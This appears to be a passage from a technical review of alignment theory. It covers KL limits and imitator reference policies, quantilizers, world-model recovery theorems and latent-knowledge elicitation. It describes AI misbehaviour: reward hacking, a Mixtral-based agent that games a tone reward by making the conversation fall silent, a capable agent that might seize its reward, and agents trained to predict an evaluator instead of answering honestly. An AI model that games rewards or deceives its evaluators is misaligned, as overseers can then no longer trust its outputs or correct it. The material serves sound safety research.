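Best-of-n is also safer than its KL divergence suggests. The chosen response can be harmful only if at least one of the $n$ samples is, so the probability of harm rises by a factor of at most $n$. With $n=16$, a one-in-a-million probability of harm rises to at most 16 in a million. A policy restricted only by a KL limit of 1.8 nats could raise the same probability to nearly one in six. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives bounds for a family of divergences that includes KL. The strictest of these divergences,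 the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, is at most $\ln n$ for best-of-n.

### When the reference policy is an imitator

Engineers can't use a trusted person as the reference policy, so they use a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution makes a KL limit much less reassuring.

Training an imitator keeps $D(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, so the imitator seldom gives a low probability to what the person does. But it may still give some probability to things the person would never do. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it 1% of the time but otherwise matches the person. Then $D(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ is only about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. So even when $D(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$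 and $D(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ are both small, $D(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{person})$ can be large.

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which combines the predictions of many hypotheses about the person it imitates. Each hypothesis has a prior weight, which rises or falls according to how well the hypothesis predicts. In Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of prediction, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs. A program of $\ell$ bits has a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs start with much more weight than long ones.

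This imitator has a remarkable error bound. If the true process $\mu$ has prior weight $w$, the imitator $\xi$ always gives a sequence at least $w$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$D(\mu\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ \ln\frac1w\ =\ K(\mu)\ln2,$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states this bound up to a constant. For a process with a description of 1,000 bits, the total error is at most about 693 nats, even over an unlimited number of steps.

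The average error per step therefore falls to zero, but the bound doesn't limit when the errors happen. If the imitator gives a 1% probability to what the person does, the error is 4.6 nats. A total error of 693 nats (1,000 bits) allows 150 such errors, and a real person would presumably take far more than 1,000 bits to describe. The bound is also an average over situations that the person's own behaviour leads to, and a trained policy may lead to quite different ones.

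### Simple behaviour in novel situations

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns what happens after an event $E$ that has never occurred before. Any hypothesis about the person can be modified by adding a clause under which the person does whatever earns nearly the maximum reward after $E$. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until $E$ occurs, so earlier data doesn't change their relative weight. If the clause takes $\Delta$ bits to write, the modified hypothesis has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. A policy that follows the clause after $E$ therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about $\Delta$ bits.

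The length of the clause depends on how simple the event and the reward function are, on a number that the search for a good policy needs, and on a constant. If the clause is 100 bits long, the policy's KL divergence from the trusted policy is at most 69 nats over its whole future. A limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow that much divergence after about 6,900 tokens.

More training data helps only because fewer simple events are left to occur, so any new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

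The theorem shows that a KL limit can permit such a policy, but not that training would find it. The policy is dangerous only if the reward is flawed enough that earning nearly the maximum requires harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible for a very capable agent, which might seize control of its own reward. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed exactly, so applying the theorem to real models requires some extrapolation.

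Real predictors may have weaker guarantees than the ideal one. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose KL gap from the ideal is at most $\eta$. Its total squared error on a process with a $K$-bit description can be of order $K+\eta\,2^K$. With $\eta=0.001$ and $K=40$, the second term is about a billion. They construct this worst case by making the predictions worse only after an opening to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability. This causes a long run of errors on a process that always starts with that opening, but it barely affects the average loss. The extra error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over processes by prior weight. A model with an excellent average loss could therefore still imitate a particular, complicated person poorly.

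### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. In a 256-token conversation between a teacher and a student, their agent wrote the teacher's lines and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was higher when the student's replies had a more positive tone. A constant KL penalty per token was hard to tune, because it either had little effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy or prevented the agent from learning. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

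With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. The agent used much of this limit on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent pursued the same strategy less successfully.

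As a judge, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average divergence per token, but silence was as common as in shorter conversations with 10 nats and more common with 20. Average divergence per token was therefore a misleading measure of how much the behaviour had changed.

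A KL limit of 10 nats lets a policy make an event certain only if the reference gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent in this way in even 1 in 22,000 conversations, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that simple, unhuman behaviour can have a small KL divergence from an imitator. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are generally simple, and it covers only one task and a handful of training runs.

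### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still reasonably plausible hypothesis assigns to it. When the hypotheses assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator requests human help with the remaining probability.

If the true process is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, which solves the problem of the button. However, a policy may have to stop and ask for help when it can't find an acceptable action, though these requests become rarer over time. The method also takes far too much computation to run exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation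 to test.

The imitator's own divergence from the person can still grow. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a bound on the total divergence that grows as $t^{2/3}$ over $t$ steps. Running the imitator 1,000 times longer makes this bound 100 times larger, although the average bound per step becomes ten times smaller.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Even with a perfectly trustworthy reference, a small KL divergence may not prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that this depends on how rare extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average reward and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

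The policy almost always behaves like the reference but occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. In the table, it earns a reward above $t$ with probability $10/t$, which raises the average reward by about 10 or more. The last two columns give the KL divergence when the reference's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ (heavy-tailed) and with probability $e^{-t}$ (not heavy-tailed).

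| Reward threshold $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy needs less KL divergence to gain the same average reward from more extreme outputs. If the high rewards come from errors, the policy can score extremely well while being no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

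They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the best policy arbitrarily useful. Their tests on two open reward models suggested light tails. One search for high-scoring text found an input so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

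However, errors probably aren't independent of usefulness in practice, so the positive result may not apply. Light tails also don't explain the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. Capping the reward removes heavy tails but can create new errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

### Limiting probability ratios

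A stricter approach is to limit how many times more likely the policy can make any output than the trusted policy does. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, in a paper presented in 2016. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

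A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by reward, then samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to their reference probabilities. This makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With $q=1/16$, a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy has at most a 16-in-a-million chance under the quantilizer. If the reference policy causes \$1 of damage on average, the quantilizer causes at most \$16 on average, even if the damage is heavy-tailed. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 2.8 nats, but a KL limit of 2.8 nats would not give either guarantee.

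Cohen and colleagues' argument is also weaker when the limit applies to probability ratios instead of KL divergence. If an imitator gives a harmful policy a probability of $2^{-100}$, a KL budget of 100 bits allows that policy to be chosen with certainty, while a quantilizer with $q=1/16$ can raise its probability by a factor of at most 16, to $2^{-96}$.

The limit also reduces performance, because it applies equally to good actions. If the reference would find a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, this quantilizer would find it at most 16 times in a billion. A smaller $q$ allows better plans but weakens the safety guarantee by the same factor. The agent also has to choose a plan for the whole episode at once. If it quantilizes each of 100 successive steps separately, the limit on the ratio becomes $16^{100}$, or about $10^{120}$, which is too large to be useful.

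### KL penalties in practice

A KL penalty can still work well in ordinary training, despite these gaps in what a KL limit guarantees. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a small KL penalty nearly eliminated reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. The model did this 42–55% of the time without the penalty and at most 0.7% of the time with it, except under one prompt, where some hacking remained. Larger penalties mainly reduced accuracy.

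A KL penalty can also suppress emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in many other situations. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) calls this defence fragile, because a little training without the penalty can bring the problem back. The penalty also made it harder to learn harmless tasks that differed from what the model already did.

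Other methods may do better than a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes one that favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect, and it beat the penalty across a range of experiments. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help the models learn.

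### Whether KL divergence predicts harmful change

Most of the evidence on this concerns forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during new training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a model's KL divergence from its original version, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. When they trained the classifier on labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, which suggests the relationship is not a coincidence.

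*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. It measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety datasets. The table shows some of its results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| New task | Training method | KL divergence | Drop on other tasks |
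|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Imitating its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| General knowledge | Imitating a larger model | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| Instruction following | Imitating a larger model | 47.8 | 6.2 points |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 points |

The model with the smallest divergence in this table forgot the most. Differences in response length may explain some of the mismatch, since the divergence is summed over tokens. In most of their comparisons, removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to training on the model's own current outputs. Both teams also measured the divergence from the original model to the trained one, which is the reverse of the penalty's direction.

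A KL check that uses only everyday prompts could miss a change in how a model responds to harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) measured KL divergence on harmful requests after fine-tuning models on apparently harmless data. Models trained on the data least likely to weaken safety stayed very close to the original on these requests.

The choice of reference model matters even more. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a base Qwen model with a safety-trained version and a version that became misaligned after training on insecure code. The base model and the misaligned version assigned about the same probability to a harmful answer, while the safety-trained version assigned it a much lower one. A model can therefore become more harmful as it moves closer to the base model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small model trained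 to reason about safety. The model's unsafe responses had a lower average KL divergence from the base model than its safe ones, so a limit on that divergence would have penalised the safe responses more.

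## Recovering an agent's world model from its behaviour

Several recent theorems compare a policy with the world, rather than with another policy as a KL limit does. If an agent can succeed only by knowing how its environment works, its choices should reflect that knowledge. An observer may then be able to extract from those choices a world model, a set of probabilities that predicts what the environment will do.

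The good regulator theorem of 1970 establishes only that some optimal controller acts as a deterministic function of the system's state, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A controller that does the same thing in every state could trivially qualify, so the theorem does not show that every good controller must contain a model of the system, although people often cite it for that claim. The newer theorems are more demanding because they require the recovered probabilities to be close to the true ones.

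### Agents that adapt to changed environments

Richens and Everitt describe a decision with a causal influence diagram. Its nodes are the environment's variables, the agent's decision and a utility, and its arrows show which nodes influence which. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent how. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment, and have to make good decisions there without practice. The agent's regret, $\delta$, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy.

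If the regret is zero for a large class of changes, the agent's choices determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that affect the utility. If the regret is at most $\delta$, the error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to $\delta$, as long as $\delta$ is small. Arrows with weak effects may be missing from the recovered diagram.

The observer recovers a probability by mixing two changed environments in which the agent makes different decisions, and varying the proportions until the decision flips. The proportion at which it flips gives an equation for the unknown probability. Richens and Everitt tried this on 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when the regret could reach 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, they recovered the direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for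 guessing.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the utility and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment. The second assumption rules out most tasks with several steps.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) covers tasks with several steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $p$ that depends on $s$, $a$ and $s'$. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state and never randomises.

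A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent has a maximum depth $n$ and a failure rate $\delta$, which now means something different from regret. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat p$ of each transition probability $p$, with

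$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error bound applies to each transition probability separately and shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals. For a perfect agent and a true probability of one half, the error is at most 0.01 at a depth of 5,001 and 0.001 at a depth of 500,001. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate needs about twice the depth for the same bound. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, Richens and colleagues also give a sharper bound, of order $\delta/\sqrt n$ plus a term of order $1/n$.

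In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals of depth $2N+1$. Both require it to return to state $s$ and take action $a$ a total of $N$ times. Under the first goal, $s'$ must follow at most $k$ times, and under the second, more than $k$ times. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. As $k$ rises, the first goal becomes easier, and a perfect agent switches to it at the median number of times $s'$ would follow. This median is within 1 of $N$ times the true probability that $s'$ follows, so the switching point reveals that probability to within about $1/N$. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two goals have similar enough chances of being achieved.

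An error bound on a transition probability is useful only if it is below 0.5, because guessing "one half" every time is never off by more than that. The theorem's bound is below 0.5 for every possible transition probability only when $(n-1)(1-\delta)$ exceeds 2, where $n$ is the goal depth and $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate. An agent with a 99% failure rate therefore has to handle goals deeper than 201. At a depth of 1, the theorem gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could recover useful limits on the probabilities from the agent's choices in this case, because an agent can be perfect at goals about the very next state if it knows only which action is best.

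### From single transitions to whole simulations

The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, but a model consists of many transition probabilities, and their errors can add up. Suppose an action leads to one of several equally likely states, and a perfect agent handles goals up to a depth of 5,001. The last column gives half the sum of the error bounds, which is an upper limit on the total variation distance when the true and recovered probabilities each sum to 1.

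| Possible next states | Limit on each probability's error | Limit for the next state as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |

In the last row, each error is tiny, but the limit for the whole distribution is useless, and so is the recovered model. A depth of 5,001 allows 2,500 attempts, and any given one of the 10,000 states will probably never come up in them. The agent's choices therefore give an estimate of zero for every next state, so the model predicts that the action leads to none of them.

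Errors also build up over time. Suppose the recovered model's distribution for the next state is always within 1% of the true one in total variation distance. We can simulate the model and the real environment side by side, with the same actions and shared random draws. As long as the two simulations are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 99%, so the chance that they have separated after $T$ steps is at most $1-0.99^T$.

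| Steps | Simple sum of errors | Largest chance that the trajectories differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 5.00 | 99.3% |

At 100 steps the simple sum is vacuous, while the sharper bound still rules out some possibilities. By 500 steps neither is of much use.

How close the true figure comes to 63% depends on the kind of error. If each step is a fair coin flip that the model gives a probability of 0.51, the total variation distance between whole trajectories is only about 8% after 100 steps. The distance is much larger when the model omits a transition. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of jamming at every step, and a perfect agent handles goals only up to a depth of 137, which gives it 68 attempts. The most likely number of jams in 68 attempts is zero, so the observer estimates the chance of jamming as zero. In the resulting model the machine never jams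 in 100 steps, but the real one jams at least once in 63% of runs.

The model still correctly ranks two possible next states if their true probabilities differ by more than twice the error, and it's fairly reliable about the next ten steps. Its long-run averages are accurate only if the system recovers quickly from whatever the model has missed. If someone clears each jam within a step, the real machine is jammed about 1% of the time, so the model's answer of zero is nearly right, but if jams last 100 steps on average, it is jammed half the time.

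For most questions about whether something will ever happen over a long period, the guarantee on the recovered world model becomes vacuous, and many safety questions are of this kind. Richens and colleagues note that for any finite goal depth, there can be rare transitions that the agent doesn't have to learn. With their method, a perfect agent's choices would first reveal a one-in-a-million transition at a goal depth of nearly 1.4 million.

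To keep the sum of the errors in a simulation below 10%, the error per step must be inversely proportional to the number of steps. By the general bound, the depth required of the agent then grows with the square of the number of steps. For transitions with two equally likely outcomes, that means a depth of about 500,000 for 100 steps and 50 million for 1,000.

### Objections about competence and observation

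The most serious objection is that no real agent is competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) calls a universal agent "generically unattainable" in a sufficiently big world and argues that capability is local, so we shouldn't expect an agent's predictive model to be equally good everywhere. The number of possible transitions supports this view. A state that records only 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible values, so a full transition table has about $10^{18}$ entries for each action.

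The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only about $n$ goals for each transition, far fewer than all the goals of depth $n$. They also tested agents that break the theorem's assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 100% and the theorem gave no bound. Yet the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Here $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. This is encouraging for average accuracy, but the environment was tiny, and a low average error can hide large errors on transitions the agent never learned.

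Real agents often randomise and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two goals can succeed half as often as the best agent without knowing which goal is easier.

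The extension to partial observation offers limited reassurance. It holds even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals have no time limit and moving at random eventually achieves as much as any other strategy. The agent only has to know which goal is more likely to be achieved. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

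Cifuentes also shows that, for a deterministic agent with a fixed failure rate below one half, the error falls with depth $n$ as $\log n/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, that is 0.0009 instead of 0.01 at a depth of 10,000. In the new proof, the agent chooses between a run of $r$ successes and a run of $s$ failures, with probabilities $p^r$ and $(1-p)^s$. These probabilities change so quickly with $p$ that even an agent with a substantial failure rate can choose wrongly only when $p$ is in a narrow range.

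However, the new goals can be nearly impossible to achieve. If each failure has a probability of 0.6, a run of 100 failures happens about once in $10^{22}$ attempts, and the agent still has to choose correctly between that and an equally unlikely outcome. In the original proof, the better of the two goals always has at least a 50% chance of success, so it would be much easier to check whether an agent has the required competence. The improvement also applies only to the depth of the goals and doesn't stop errors from adding up over states or time steps.

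These theorems show only that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. They also take the agent's goal as given.

### Training an agent to report what it knows

Developers often don't know what goal an agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for an AI system that answers questions, including questions about variables its developers can't observe. The paper also uses causal influence diagrams. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent's own model makes most likely. A football referee who wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes can therefore be honest without being truthful.

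Their main theorem concerns training in which an evaluator rewards the answers it judges to be correct. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. For example, an engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. During training, an agent that answers honestly and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict behave identically. Training may produce either one if the method does not favour some optimally performing agents over others. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly.

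The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internals. It also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address the problem of translating between their concepts, which natural latents are meant to solve.

The approximate part of the paper supports a more hopeful result. If the agent's observations are enough to determine the true answer, and the agent is capable enough, then its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Friedl and colleagues' proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that the agent's model is close to the truth. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$, each conditional probability in its model is within $C\delta$ of the true value, for some constant $C$.

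The probability of an answer $Y=y$ depends on $Y$ and all its ancestors, the variables that influence it directly or indirectly. Call these $k$ variables $B_1,\dots,B_k$. The proof replaces the agent's probabilities with the true ones, one variable at a time, and adds up the changes:

$$\left|P_{\text{agent}}(y)-P_{\text{true}}(y)\right|\ \le\ C\delta\sum_{i=1}^{k}|\mathrm{dom}(B_i)|,$$

where $|\mathrm{dom}(B_i)|$ is the number of values that $B_i$ can take. The error is therefore of order $k\delta$. Friedl and colleagues then write it as $O(\delta)$ for a fixed diagram, and note that the hidden constant would grow if one compared diagrams of growing size.

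### What order δ leaves out

The notation $O(\delta)$ means that the error is at most some constant times $\delta$ once $\delta$ is small enough. The constant can't depend on $\delta$, but it can depend on anything else that stays fixed. In a single diagram, the number of variables and their possible values are fixed, so the notation is correct. It is also enough for the theorem, which only requires that some level of capability suffices. But calculating the level a larger system needs requires an explicit expression for the constant.

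As well as summing over variables, the proof has to divide by the probability of the agent's observations, because the agent answers after seeing them. If the agent sees 20 independent yes-or-no measurements, each equally likely to be yes or no, every combination has a probability of about one in a million. An error that is small for the whole model can then be large compared with the probability of the combination the agent saw.

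The table shows how small the regret must be for this argument to guarantee a correct answer. It assumes that $C=1$, that utility runs from 0 to 1, that every variable is binary, and that all combinations of measurements are equally likely. $k$ counts the answer, the measurements and all their ancestors.

| Variables ($k$) | Measurements | Probability of each combination | Regret must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
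| 10 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.00125 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0000024 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0000000024 |

The requirement tightens linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with the number of measurements. These are worst-case figures, so a real agent might answer correctly with far more regret.

Setting $C=1$ is also optimistic, because $C$ can grow with the diagram. Richens and Everitt's proof starts from the variables that affect the utility directly and works back along the arrows. At each variable, it divides by how much changing that variable would shift the comparison between two decisions. In a chain where each link passes on half of any change, that shift falls to about one in a million after 20 links, so $C$ is at least of order one million. A regret of one in a million then gives no useful limit on the probabilities at the far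 end of the chain. A better proof wouldn't help much, because an agent that loses almost nothing by being wrong about a distant variable has little need to know about it.

The theorem holds for "almost all" diagrams, which excludes those where a variable on the path has no effect on expected utility. It still covers diagrams where the effect is tiny, but their constants are enormous. The impossibility theorem avoids all these problems because it has no error term. It compares two agents that behave identically in training, however many variables the diagram has.
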